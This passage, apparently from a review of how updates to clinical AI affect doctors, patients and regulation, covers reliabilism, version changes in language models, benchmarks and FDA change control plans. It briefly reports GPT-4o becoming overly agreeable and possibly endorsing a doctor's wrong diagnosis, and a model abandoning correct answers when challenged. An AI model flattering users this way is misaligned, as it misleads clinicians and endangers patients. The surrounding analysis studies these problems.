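- *Defer to the system.* The philosophers Bjerring and Busch think a doctor who wants to believe what is most likely true should adopt the verdict of a superior system, though they worry that this conflicts with patient-centred care.
- *Let the doctor overrule it.* Many guidelines require that a human can override the system, but they seldom specify when she should.
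- *Ask another doctor.* Kempt and Nagel recommend a second human opinion whenever an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts the doctor in charge.

Pozzi and colleagues test these rules on a hypothetical 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. The system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor would rather monitor the patient without drugs, partly because the patient is stable and fears another bleed. Deferring to the system would ignore what she has learned from the patient, overruling it would disregard its warning about the clot, and waiting for a colleague could delay urgent treatment. A short course of blood thinners might take account of both views. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no single rule suits every disagreement. They also warn that a doctor and a system can agree and both be wrong, and that the agreement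 makes the doctor more confident.

Updates create a further problem for Kempt and Nagel's rule. Suppose a doctor wrongly diagnoses x and the model gives y. Under the rule, a colleague reviews the case and may catch the mistake. If an update then changes the model's answer to x, the next patient with the same findings gets no second opinion.

### Trusting a process without understanding it

Perhaps the doctor doesn't need to know why the system gave y. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend this kind of answer for computer simulations, which carry out far more steps than anyone could check. The central claim of their view, computational reliabilism, is that someone who believes a result because it came from a reliable simulation is justified, even without following the steps. A process is reliable if it tends to produce a high proportion of true results, so a single lucky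 success doesn't make it reliable.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gives the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today and you can still use it tomorrow, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too. If an unreliable machine made today's good cup by luck, you have much less reason to expect another.

Evidence of reliability can come from four sources:

- *Verification and validation.* Developers check that the software carries out its mathematics correctly and that its results match observations.
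- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers check whether differently built models give the same result.
- *Track record.* Earlier uses show where the methods succeeded and failed.
- *Expert knowledge.* Specialists judge the system, though Durán and Formanek consider this weak evidence by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Durán and Formanek go further than ordinary reliabilism by requiring a researcher who relies on one of these checks to be able to give reasons for thinking the check is reliable.

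Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine. They imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses and argue that staff are justified in believing its results if it is reliable, even though nobody can explain them. They also argue that adding an explanation program only moves the problem, because that program is opaque too and staff would need a reason to believe its account of the first system. This is a strong argument against relying on heatmaps and similar tools. It is weaker against a small additive model, because a doctor can read the model's actual calculation.

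The theory leaves doctors free to decide how to act on a reliable system's output. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a model that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Two doctors might accept the prediction but act differently, both for safety. One might give antibiotics at once, and the other might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma add that doctors should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and to understand the quality of the input data. So even on this view, doctors need to test outputs against what they know.

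### Which version the evidence describes

Goldman's example assumes that you still have the same machine. An update replaces the machine, so the old version's track record no longer directly supports trust in the current one. The doctor in Hatherley's example may have been justified in believing x when the old version gave it, but that alone does not justify believing y.

Reliability can also differ between places. Durán and Jongsma mention Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, which was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. And it can differ between groups of patients, which makes it hard to follow the advice to defer to whichever of doctor and system is more reliable. These invented accuracy figures show the difficulty:

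| Patients tested | Doctors | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients in the maker's test | 85% | 88% | 91% |
| Patients at this hospital | 86% | 87% | 84% |
| Patients with kidney disease | 80% | 70% | 83% |

A patient with kidney disease at this hospital belongs to all three groups. The doctor does better than the new version in the hospital's figures, but worse in the maker's overall figures and those for kidney disease. Figures for kidney patients at this hospital would be more relevant, but the hospital may have too few of them to test. Hatherley argues that there may be no obvious reason to prefer one level of comparison to the others.

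He also thinks that systems are rarely, if ever, demonstrably more reliable than doctors. That now looks too strong for written cases, since language models working alone outperformed the doctors in the experiments by Goh, Spitzer and their colleagues. It is still hard to establish that a particular version is more reliable than doctors on a particular ward.

A reliabilist can reply that the maker should validate each new version. Durán and Formanek already require researchers to reconfirm the sources of reliability as they change. This is a good answer for a model refit once a year, but it becomes harder to carry out as updates become more frequent. A hospital needs roughly 385 patients with known diagnoses to estimate an accuracy of about 90% to within three percentage points. If it sees 200 suitable patients a week, that takes about two weeks. It needs about 7,700 patients, or 38 weeks,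 to get the same precision for a group that makes up 5% of patients. Stored records would speed this up, but they may predate the change in patients or equipment that prompted the update.

Hatherley mainly objects that such tests miss the disruption to doctors' mental models. Grote similarly argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity matters insofar as it undermines two purposes: making sure a model works in new settings, and helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together. Tests of the model alone address only the first. A reliabilist could accept this and test doctors working with each new version. That would be the right test, but it would cost more, and the results could change as doctors got used to the version.

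Perhaps a better reply is to assess the whole process of updating instead of each version. Doctors trust a laboratory that changes its chemicals because its staff check every new batch. They could similarly trust a maker that tested every update on relevant groups, withdrew bad updates, and had a long record of doing so successfully. This could justify a general presumption in favour of y. But the doctor's own evidence would still matter if the patient had a symptom that fitted x and that the system couldn't record.

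### Whether this holds software to a double standard

People also change their advice without explaining why. A colleague may recommend one treatment in spring and another in autumn, and committees often revise guidelines for diseases such as diabetes and cancer for reasons that many doctors never learn. A critic could therefore say that Hatherley expects more of software than of people.

Hatherley accepts that unexplained changes in human advice also cause trouble. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, guidance on protective equipment for healthcare staff changed often and without clear reasons, leaving doctors confused and distrustful. But he thinks software deserves more concern. A doctor can ask a colleague why her advice has changed, and people usually change their advice for reasons that others can discover, whereas a minor update can dramatically alter a model's outputs. Users are also prone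 to automation bias, and one model can influence millions of decisions.

People may be less able to explain themselves than Hatherley suggests. Durán and Jongsma cite Zerilli and colleagues, who reject the assumption that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions. Still, a colleague's answer gives the doctor something to check, such as a new trial or an overlooked blood test. Kerasidou and Kerasidou discuss the philosopher Dylan Popowicz's view that a medical authority can tell others what counts as a good reason and what the evidence shows. A colleague can do this even if she can't describe exactly how she reached her diagnosis. Guidelines usually cite published evidence that a doctor can look up.

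A bad update can harm many patients before anyone notices, but a maker can also test a new version on thousands of old cases before releasing it, which nobody can do with a colleague. The double-standard objection therefore succeeds against the demand that software explain every step of its calculation, but it is weaker against the more modest demand that a doctor be able to find out what changed and whether it matters for her patient.

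### Explaining why the answer changed

The doctor wants to know why the system gives y now when it gave x before. Hatherley calls an answer to this question a bi-factual explanation, because both outputs really occurred, and takes the term from the computer scientist Tim Miller. Hatherley found that developers had paid little attention to producing such explanations. Many tools that explain a model's output don't address the doctor's question. A counterfactual explanation, for example, describes how the findings would have to differ for the current version's output to change. It might state that a patient's risk would be 8% if the blood test had found no troponin.

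In the chest pain example, where the risk fell from 30% to 12%, a bi-factual explanation might show a fall of 15 percentage points due to kidney disease and 5 due to troponin, partly offset by a rise of 2 due to age. The doctor could then see that the update had probably corrected the old fault with kidney patients, and stop discounting the figure. To produce this explanation, the maker would have to keep the old version and run both on the same record. If it ran them on different patients, a small difference between the patients might account for part of the change.

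Hatherley expects bi-factual explanations to share the weaknesses of other explanations added afterwards. They would only approximate what had changed, so a plausible but wrong one could make the doctor too confident in y. They would also give her more to read. Comparing versions could also make the errors larger. If the estimate for kidney disease may be off by 4 points in each version, the estimated change may be off by 8. Even a perfect explanation would show only what had changed, so the doctor would still need medical knowledge to judge whether the change was an improvement.

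Makers could also issue what Hatherley calls update cards, which would list changes in a model's accuracy, training data and known errors. Doctors could learn from a card that the model now handles kidney disease differently, but not why one patient's result changed. Makers could hardly keep the cards up to date if they changed the model every other day.

A readable model avoids much of the difficulty. Suppose the chest pain model were additive and the update had only lowered the kidney disease term's contribution to the log-odds by 1.1. That would reduce a risk of 30% to about 12%, and the doctor could find the change by comparing the two versions' curves. She might not know which training records had caused it, but she could judge whether it made medical sense. Hatherley concludes that until better methods exist, readable models may often be the best choice for high-stakes decisions.

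### What the doctor can tell the patient

A patient who returns after an update may also want to know why the advice has changed. Hatherley and Sparrow expect doctors to struggle to identify which factors led to a recommendation or what would have changed it. This makes it harder for doctor and patient to decide together, even if the doctor can truthfully say that the system is more accurate than the alternatives.

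Durán and Jongsma think a doctor mainly needs to explain the treatments and what they would mean for the patient, and doesn't need to explain the algorithm. They think systems that offer only one treatment are a greater threat to patients' choices. Such a system might favor the treatment that extends life most, when a patient may care more about avoiding suffering. A system could instead rank several suitable treatments, and the doctor could discuss their risks with the patient.

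Funer (2022), in *The Deception of Certainty*, gives the example of a patient deciding whether to have a COVID-19 vaccine after hearing about rare but serious side effects. Some patients will be satisfied with the probabilities, but others need to know how researchers arrived at those figures and why their doctor thinks the vaccine is right for them. Funer argues that doctors must be able to give such reasons, even though many patients never ask. He accepts that accuracy is often enough, but thinks that some medical decisions, perhaps most, also require transparency.

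Durán and Jongsma's approach helps the patient choose what to do next after an update but does not explain why the advice changed. The doctor can largely meet Funer's standard if her own examination also supports y, because she can then give medical reasons. If she relies on the output alone, she can honestly tell the patient only that the software has changed, how well the new version did in tests, and that she does not know why its answer is different.

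A disagreement between doctor and system can also help the patient. In the blood clot case, it shows that more than one treatment is reasonable given the evidence, so the patient's fear of bleeding is a good reason to prefer one of them.

Hatherley and Sparrow think adaptive models are unlikely to affect patient consent when they only support a doctor's decision, since doctors do not usually have to tell patients which technologies informed their advice. They think an adaptive model may affect consent when it helps deliver the treatment, as in robotic surgery or, hypothetically, AI-guided radiotherapy. A patient who returns for a second treatment or moves to another hospital may then face different risks, and a standard leaflet would not cover these differences. The patient may need to know the risks of the particular version, but the maker may be unable to state them.

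Supporting a decision is harder to distinguish from delivering a treatment in practice. If a busy doctor accepts a recommendation without checking it, the system in effect determines the treatment, though its official role is only advisory.

Hatherley has argued on both sides of whether doctors must tell patients that they used such a system. *Data over dialogue* holds that they must when the system recommends treatment, because silence can interfere with patients' choices and stop them from exercising a right to refuse AI involvement. In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, Hatherley (2024) rejects a general duty to disclose, whether based on risk, patients' rights, autonomy or the importance of the information to the patient. He adds that compulsory disclosure could harm patients by helping those who misuse a system avoid blame.

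## Language models whose versions change in clinical use

In Hatherley's example, a doctor got a different diagnosis for the same findings because of an update. A language model can also give different answers to the same question without an update, so a doctor who sees an answer change has to consider chance as well as a change to the software. More than one company may have been able to make that change.

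### Who can change the answer

Hunton and colleagues describe several ways language models reach clinicians. Some clinicians type questions into general chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude, often on their own phones and without hospital oversight. Others use medical assistants such as OpenEvidence, which search the medical literature and cite it. Software that listens to consultations and drafts notes increasingly suggests tests and treatments too.

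Often one company makes the language model in a hospital tool and another, the vendor, builds the product around it. The hospital may also control some settings, such as which local guidelines the tool searches. In *AusClinBench*, a test of 28 models on Australian medical rules, Epstein (2026) writes from experience as a general practitioner that practices rarely learn which model a product uses.

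One of Epstein's questions asks how long an Aboriginal teenager should take preventive antibiotics after one episode of acute rheumatic fever that did not damage the heart. A 2017 review gave ten years, or until age 21. Since 2020, Australian guidance has given at least five years or until 21, whichever is longer. A doctor who asks this question could get a different answer if any of these changed:

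- *The model version.* Of the 28 models, 19 gave the current rule and eight gave the 2017 one, so replacing one model with another could change the answer.
- *Hidden instructions.* The maker or vendor can place text before the user's question that the user never sees. An instruction to be brief might lead the model to answer "five years" and leave out the condition about age.
- *Retrieved documents.* A tool that finds the 2017 review may repeat the old rule. Epstein's own answer key relied on that review until October 2026 and marked the current rule wrong.
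- *Sampling settings.* Software usually chooses a model's words partly by chance, and these settings control how much.

The maker can vary the model from one question to the next. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* describes how ChatGPT's default setting for GPT-5.2 sent each question to one of two variants, Instant or Thinking, without letting users see or control the choice.

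### Telling chance from an update

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives each possible next token a score z. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + …)

T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose that at T = 1 the next word is "five" with a probability of 70% and "ten" with 30%. Lowering T to 0.5 changes these to 84% and 16%. Each word drawn affects the ones that follow, so after drawing "ten" the model may produce as fluent a justification for ten years as it would have for five.

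Fixing a language model's parameters is not enough to make its answers repeatable. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always pick the most likely token, which removes most of the chance variation, but an update can then change the answer abruptly. If an update lowers the probability of "five" from 70% to 45% and "ten" becomes the most likely token, a doctor who always saw "five" will now always see "ten".

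Researchers have to ask each version the same question several times to tell whether answers differ because of an update or by chance. Suppose the old version recommends a scan in 90% of runs and the new one in 40%. An answer from the old version will then differ from an answer from the new one 58% of the time. But two answers from the same version also differ by chance, 18% of the time for the old version and 48% for the new one, an average of 33%. The update accounts for the other 25 points, which is the square of the difference between the two rates, (0.9 − 0.4)² = 0.25.

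*Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* reports that Gemini's answers changed in seven of 12 cases between April 2024 and March 2025, Copilot's in five and ChatGPT's in four. Some changes brought the advice closer to guidelines and others took it further away. The researchers attribute the changes to both chance and updates, but the results are hard to interpret because the counts do not show how much each contributed.

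### How often repeated answers differ

Recent models usually give the same answer when a question is repeated, if the answer has a fixed form. Epstein ran one model twice in July 2026 with the temperature at zero, and eight of 284 answers differed (2.8%). One likely reason is rounding in the provider's computers, which can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested 13 models three times on 1,273 questions. Depending on the model, between 92.3% and 100% of questions got the same answer all three times.

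Answers in ordinary prose vary more. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) sent 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, submitting each question three times through every route they tested. Two GPT-5.3 answers to the same question, sent the same way, shared only about 65% of the clinical concepts they added, such as diagnoses, tests and referrals. The answers didn't necessarily contradict each other, since one may have left out a test that the other mentioned. But a doctor who reads only one answer won't know what another run would have added.

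Older models were less consistent, even on exams. In *Performance of large language models*, GPT-3.5 took a radiation and cancer biology exam five times and kept only 67% to 79% of its answers from one attempt to the next, though its total score stayed between 60% and 62%. These figures are not a sound basis for judging current models, but they show that a model's score can stay steady while many of its answers change.

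### What changed from one version to the next

The same problem affects comparisons between versions. In *Performance stability despite iteration*, Wang, Qin and Wu (2026) compared two generations of DeepSeek and ChatGPT on 600 questions from China's 2024 medical licensing exam. DeepSeek's correct answers fell from 552 to 546, and ChatGPT's rose from 523 to 536. Neither change was statistically significant. The researchers asked each question once and did not report how many answers changed. DeepSeek's versions made 48 and 54 mistakes, so its answers to anywhere from 6 to 102 questions could have switched between right and wrong.

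Epstein's results include earlier and later models from the same makers, and count separately the questions on which a model said it did not know. In this table the models had no access to the rules:

| Earlier and later model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 | 72.8%, 83.2% | 25.0%, 16.1% | 2.2%, 0.7% |
| Kimi K2.6, K3 | 61.8%, 78.1% | 23.5%, 20.4% | 14.7%, 1.5% |
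| DeepSeek V4 Pro, V4 Pro 0813 | 63.2%, 69.3% | 30.1%, 29.9% | 6.6%, 0.7% |
| Grok 4.5, 4.6 | 77.2%, 76.6% | 19.1%, 19.0% | 3.7%, 4.4% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max, 3.8 Max | 64.7%, 57.4% | 32.4%, 36.8% | 2.9%, 5.9% |

With about 137 questions per model, chance could easily explain the smaller differences and Qwen's fall, but not Kimi's drop in declined answers from 20 to two. Kimi's share of correct answers rose by 16 percentage points, but its share of wrong answers fell by only three. A doctor who had learned to expect the old model to decline questions it could not answer would trust the new one too much, even though the new one is more accurate. Epstein did not check whether each refusal was appropriate.

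A product's hidden settings can affect different versions of a model differently. Pu and colleagues compared ChatGPT, which adds its maker's instructions and other settings, with direct access to the same models without added instructions. GPT-5.3 asked the user for more information in 76% of ChatGPT answers and 54% of direct ones. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 52% and 77%. The clinical content differed much less between the two routes, overlapping only slightly less than it did between repeated runs. A hospital that tested a model directly would have learned something about its medical content but could have misjudged how it behaves in the finished product.

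Makers have also changed models without changing their names. *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0* compares GPT-4o's treatment recommendations for four cancer cases in August 2024 with its recommendations a year later. The average quality score rose from 0.5 to 0.88. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* describes a change for the worse, when GPT-4o became overly agreeable in the chat interface. If a doctor had suggested a wrong diagnosis, it might have agreed. A doctor using a product today would have as little warning if its model changed under the same name.

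### Finding where an update made things worse

A vendor can calculate compatibility separately for a group of patients, but only if someone thinks to check that group. Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Model ChangeLists*, propose a method that searches for such groups in three stages:

1. *Discovery.* Software converts each test example into a list of numbers, so that similar examples get similar numbers. It then looks for groups, called slices, of similar examples on which the update had a similar effect.
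2. *Attribution.* The software suggests a description of each slice, such as "black and white photos". A person corrects it and labels a small sample to check that it fits.
3. *Release.* The maker publishes a searchable list of the slices and how performance changed on each.

The team tried this on updates to three image-tagging services and three language models. In image tagging, they found 63 significant declines on particular slices. Google's service improved overall, but its accuracy at detecting stop signs fell by more than 60 percentage points. Eyuboglu and colleagues say that overall improvements hid all 63 declines. This is a little overstated, because one of the three services became slightly worse overall.

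The evidence for language models is weaker. An update to GPT-3 improved its score on 21% of questions and lowered it on 14%, so scores changed on 35% of questions even though the average gain was modest. But the team found no group of questions on which a language model became significantly worse. One model's score on medical questions fell by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but there were only 63 such questions. These models are long out of date, and the method is more useful today than the results.

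A vendor could apply the method to thousands of stored clinical questions and might find, for example, that an update had worsened answers about children's drug doses. Chance variation would be less of a problem than it is for single answers, because it turns right answers wrong about as often as it turns wrong answers right and so tends to cancel out across a slice. The larger problem is that the slices explained only 5% to 17% of the variation in how the image-tagging updates affected individual examples, so a doctor could not assume that an update had left everything outside the list unchanged.

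Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for ways to flag individual questions that a language model's old version got right and its new version gets wrong, so that software could send them to the old version. They tested small models on non-medical questions and found no signal that worked best for every task and update. The approach requires the maker to keep the old version running.

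### What a doctor can check in an answer

A language model's advice is much easier to test than a bare risk score, because the doctor can examine the model's reasons, look up its sources and ask further questions. If a model recommends five years of antibiotics and quotes the current guideline, she can open the guideline and check whether it applies to the patient.

The reasons a language model gives for its answer may not show how the answer arose. The model produces both by choosing likely words. If it writes the reasons after the answer, they cannot have led to it. Reasons written first can affect the answer, but they may leave out other influences, such as a hidden instruction to prefer certain drugs. A doctor can still judge the reasons as an argument, and a sound argument supports the advice however the model arrived at it. But the reasons are a much poorer guide to what the model will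 recommend for the next patient or after an update.

An answer can also acknowledge a rule without following it. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models the text of revised guidelines. One small model recognised the revision in 90.8% of its answers but fully applied it in only 58.5%. Even the strongest model had a gap of 20 percentage points between the two rates. A doctor who sees the new guideline mentioned in the first line might reasonably assume that the rest of the advice follows it.

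Sources need the same care. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), GPT-5.4 gave word-for-word quotations for about 98% of its clinical claims in each of three rounds, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 56% to 59%. An exact quotation can still fail to support the claim, and *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* makes this point about authoritative sources in general. The sources also change from run to run. When Pu and colleagues repeated a question to GPT-5.4 by the same route, only about 17% of all the web pages cited appeared in both answers.

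With follow-up questions, a doctor can change one finding and see whether the advice changes. This test could have exposed the asthma error in the pneumonia network. Challenging the answer is riskier, because the model may abandon a correct one. Most of the ten models that Epstein challenged in July 2026 kept their correct answers, but one abandoned 20% of its correct answers.

Asking again in a new conversation avoids that pressure, but getting the same answer is weak evidence that it is correct. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, ran older models 100 times on each case and found no correlation between consistency and diagnostic accuracy. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), the model whose answers changed least when researchers reworded the questions was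 also the least accurate, at 33% to 44%. If the answers differ, though, the doctor learns that the model could easily give either one and that she should look the question up.

### An exam for devices

Regulators face the same checking problem on a larger scale. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for comments on how it might assess devices that use generative AI, which includes language models. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not guidance and does not change policy. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) explains the agency's concern that a device that accepts free text may have too many possible inputs and outputs for testers to try a representative sample, as they normally do with software.

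Medical schools and licensing boards cannot test a doctor on every possible patient either. They examine a sample of her knowledge, supervise her practice and reassess her later. The FDA is considering a similar "competency-based" approach for devices, which Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes in detail:

- *Benchmarking* tests the device without patients, on up to ten abilities. They include recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and giving consistent answers when testers repeat or reword a question.
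- *Clinical confirmation* tests it under more realistic conditions. The maker might use old patient records, hide the device's outputs while it runs in a working clinic, or carry out a full prospective study.
- *Monitoring* continues after release, with repeated benchmarks and clinicians reviewing samples of real answers.

The amount of evidence would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The maker would have to test the finished device as clinicians or patients will use it, and could not rely on tests of the language model alone. Pu and colleagues found differences between ChatGPT and direct access, which support this requirement. Epstein would also require the underlying model to meet a minimum standard for knowledge of local rules.

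The comparison with doctors is limited because examiners have long experience of what a doctor who passes can usually do in practice, but much less with language models. A model's strong results in one area may also be a poor guide to its results in another. Epstein's highest-scoring model got at least 92% of questions right in four areas but only 79% on the rules for subsidised medicines.

### What a pass says about the next version

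An exam pass becomes less reliable evidence about a language model than about a doctor, because an update can replace the model that passed while the product keeps its name. The pass is still some evidence about the new version, since total scores often change little, as they did on the Chinese exam. It is much weaker evidence of which questions the new version will get wrong, or whether it will still indicate when it lacks an answer.

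The maker could repeat the benchmarks after each update with fairly little work, because software can ask and score the questions. But small benchmarks give imprecise results, so a fall of a few points could easily go unnoticed. Epstein's highest-scoring model, for example, got 127 of 137 questions right, and the 95% interval for its accuracy ran from 87% to 96%. Clinical studies are harder to repeat. OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant on March 16, 2026 and released the GPT-5.5 family on April 23, so a two-month study of the March version could have ended after its successor came out.

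The device maker also has to know that an update has happened. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA asks how makers could detect changes to another company's model, for instance through contracts or technical controls. Innolitics, a firm that helps makers obtain clearance, has suggested running the same test every night. The maker would first need to know how many answers differ by chance. If 2.8% differ between identical runs, about 14 of 500 will differ on an ordinary night. Sixteen would be within normal variation, but 40 would be good evidence that something had changed.

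The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, partly because it would save makers money. Lenz (2026) observes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency has previously been reluctant to do this. Monitoring can reveal faults that no earlier test would have found, but by then patients may already have received bad advice.

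Makers can reduce the problem by giving the language model less to decide. In June 2026, UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it calls the first medical software with a patient-facing language model, according to McGuireWoods. Innolitics describes the device as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol. A test of such a protocol remains valid when the language model changes, as long as the new model still correctly passes on what the patient said.

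## Rules for models that change, and who is told

Regulators usually assess a medical device once and expect it to stay much the same afterwards. *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2019) describes the dilemma that a learning model creates. A regulator can authorise only the version it examined, but that version may lose accuracy as patients and equipment change. If the regulator lets the model keep learning, doctors will soon be using a version that no regulator has examined. *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?* (Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues, 2024) notes that most ethical discussion of adaptive models has concerned this dilemma, known as the update problem.

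*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that European makers often sell models that stay fixed, because each significant change may require a costly new assessment. The FDA also generally requires a new application for a significant change, but makers can submit an optional predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes it lists without applying again. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022.

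### What a plan contains

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends what a plan should include, and officials explained the details in a webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025). A plan has three parts:

- *Description of modifications.* The maker lists each change it intends to make.
- *Modification protocol.* For each change, the maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the new version and release it. The protocol also sets the results that the new version must achieve.
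- *Impact assessment.* The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

A plan can cover retraining on new data or accepting the same kind of input from a new source, such as another make of camera. It generally cannot change what the device is for. MedTech Dive gives the FDA's example of an intensive care alarm that detects when a patient is becoming unstable. Under a plan, the maker could retrain it to give fewer false alarms, but would need a new application to make it predict instability in advance.

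The guidance also calls for makers to keep test data separate from training data, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026). *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes that if a new version fails its tests, the FDA recommends that the maker record the failure and not release that version. The maker chooses the measures, subject to the FDA's agreement, so a protocol could include the measures of learning and retention that Burgon and colleagues proposed.

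The maker should also state whether staff will install each change manually or the software will make it automatically. The guidance covers models that learn continuously, but the FDA suggests that makers set limits on automatic changes and discuss them with the agency before applying. Changes can be global, so that every copy stays the same, or local, so that the software differs between hospitals or patients.

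The maker should state in the device's labelling, which includes its instructions, that the device has an authorised plan. The FDA recommends that the maker update the labelling after each change to describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. The maker should also explain how it will tell users about changes, for instance through a version history. In the webinar, officials did not mention listing the kinds of patient whose results would change, although an experienced user would need this information most.

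### A faster lesion detector

One of the FDA's examples is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers while a doctor examines a patient. The maker sells it with a drug that makes lesions easier to see. The system's plan allows retraining to speed up detection, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels.

In the FDA's first scenario, retraining makes the system process images 20% faster, and its accuracy in tests is statistically equivalent to the original's. The maker followed the plan, so it can release the new version without applying again. In the second scenario, the maker wants to use the system with a different dose of the drug. The plan does not cover this, and the change could affect safety, so the maker has to submit a new application.

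Some of what doctors had learned about the old version could still be wrong for the faster one. Suppose the maker tests both versions on 100 cancerous lesions and each finds 90. The new version might find only 84 of the 90 that the old one found, plus six that the old one missed. Sensitivity is unchanged, so the new version passes. But a doctor who had learned to search where the old version tended to miss lesions may not look for the six that only the new version misses. The compatibility score for these lesions, 84/90 or 0.93, would reveal the change. A maker could include a minimum compatibility score in its protocol.

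For the impact assessment, the FDA recommends comparing each changed version with the original device. This can reveal a gradual decline over several updates, each too small to cause concern alone. But after a few updates, doctors are used to the most recent version, and a comparison with the original does not show how much the next update will surprise them.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve, a locked model that helps doctors diagnose the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, was updated under a plan. The retrained version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. The protocol also required comparing the two versions within separate groups of patients, to confirm that the new one was not worse by more than a set margin. This could reveal a decline among older patients, for example,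 that the overall figures had hidden.

### How many makers use plans, and how they notify users

Few makers have used this route. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, and only 43 (5.4%) had a plan. Makers of the other 751 can still change them by applying for each significant change, and can make smaller changes without applying.

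According to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), 74% of the plans reported how the maker would notify users. Those makers intended to use these routes, and 55% of them chose more than one:

| Route | Share of devices with a notification plan |
|---|---|
| Labelling or instructions for use | 70% |
| Message in the device's interface | 33% |
| Direct correspondence | 30% |
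| Release notes | 18% |

An on-screen message is probably the most likely to reach a doctor during a shift, but makers reported one for only about a quarter of devices with plans. A letter may go to a hospital manager, and few doctors are likely to reread the instructions for software they use every day. These figures describe what makers publicly said they would do, not whether doctors received or understood the notices.

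Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and conclude that the barriers have not yet been identified. One barrier may be that makers have to predict their changes. The FDA advises them to include only a limited number of specific changes that they can test, but a maker often cannot know in advance which fault it will need to fix.

Predetermined change control plans are becoming more common in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology AI devices with such plans by April 2026. The FDA cleared 22 of them in 2025. The devices' public summaries scored an average of 5 out of 8 for completeness. They did not mention continuous performance monitoring or what decline in performance would lead the maker to retrain the model.

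### Whether any device may update itself

In November 2024 an FDA official, Jessica Paulsen, said the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on overseeing such devices, still describes marketed devices as "generally locked", which allows for exceptions. There appears to be no public report since then of the FDA authorising automatic updates. The public summaries of authorised plans omit too much to show whether any plan allows different versions at different hospitals. Clinicians already encounter locally trained models, however, because hospitals train their own copies of Epic's second sepsis model.

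China does not allow a device to learn while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. Makers can retrain a model on new data without a new application if its performance does not change by a statistically significant amount. An update could therefore change many patients' results without regulatory review, as long as its new errors and its corrections roughly balanced.

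### Software that clinicians can check for themselves

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises doctors does not need FDA authorisation if it meets several conditions. One is that the professional using it can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists this review condition as current law in June 2026, but describes the FDA's recent update of its guidance on such software as part of a "somewhat deregulatory approach". Only Congress can remove the condition, though the FDA can change how strictly it applies it.

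An additive model like Caruana's pneumonia model should meet the condition fairly easily, but a bare score from a neural network gives a doctor nothing to review. Language models are harder to classify because the reasons they give may not reflect how they reached their answers. A language model could qualify if "basis" means a medical argument that a doctor can check, but almost no opaque model could if it means the actual cause of the output.

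The legal test is whether a professional can review the advice, but busy clinicians often don't, as Lebovitz and colleagues saw among radiologists. Exempt software is also outside the FDA's rules on changes, so its maker can update it without a plan or a new application. This matters more to a doctor who relies on her experience of the old version than to one who checks every recommendation.

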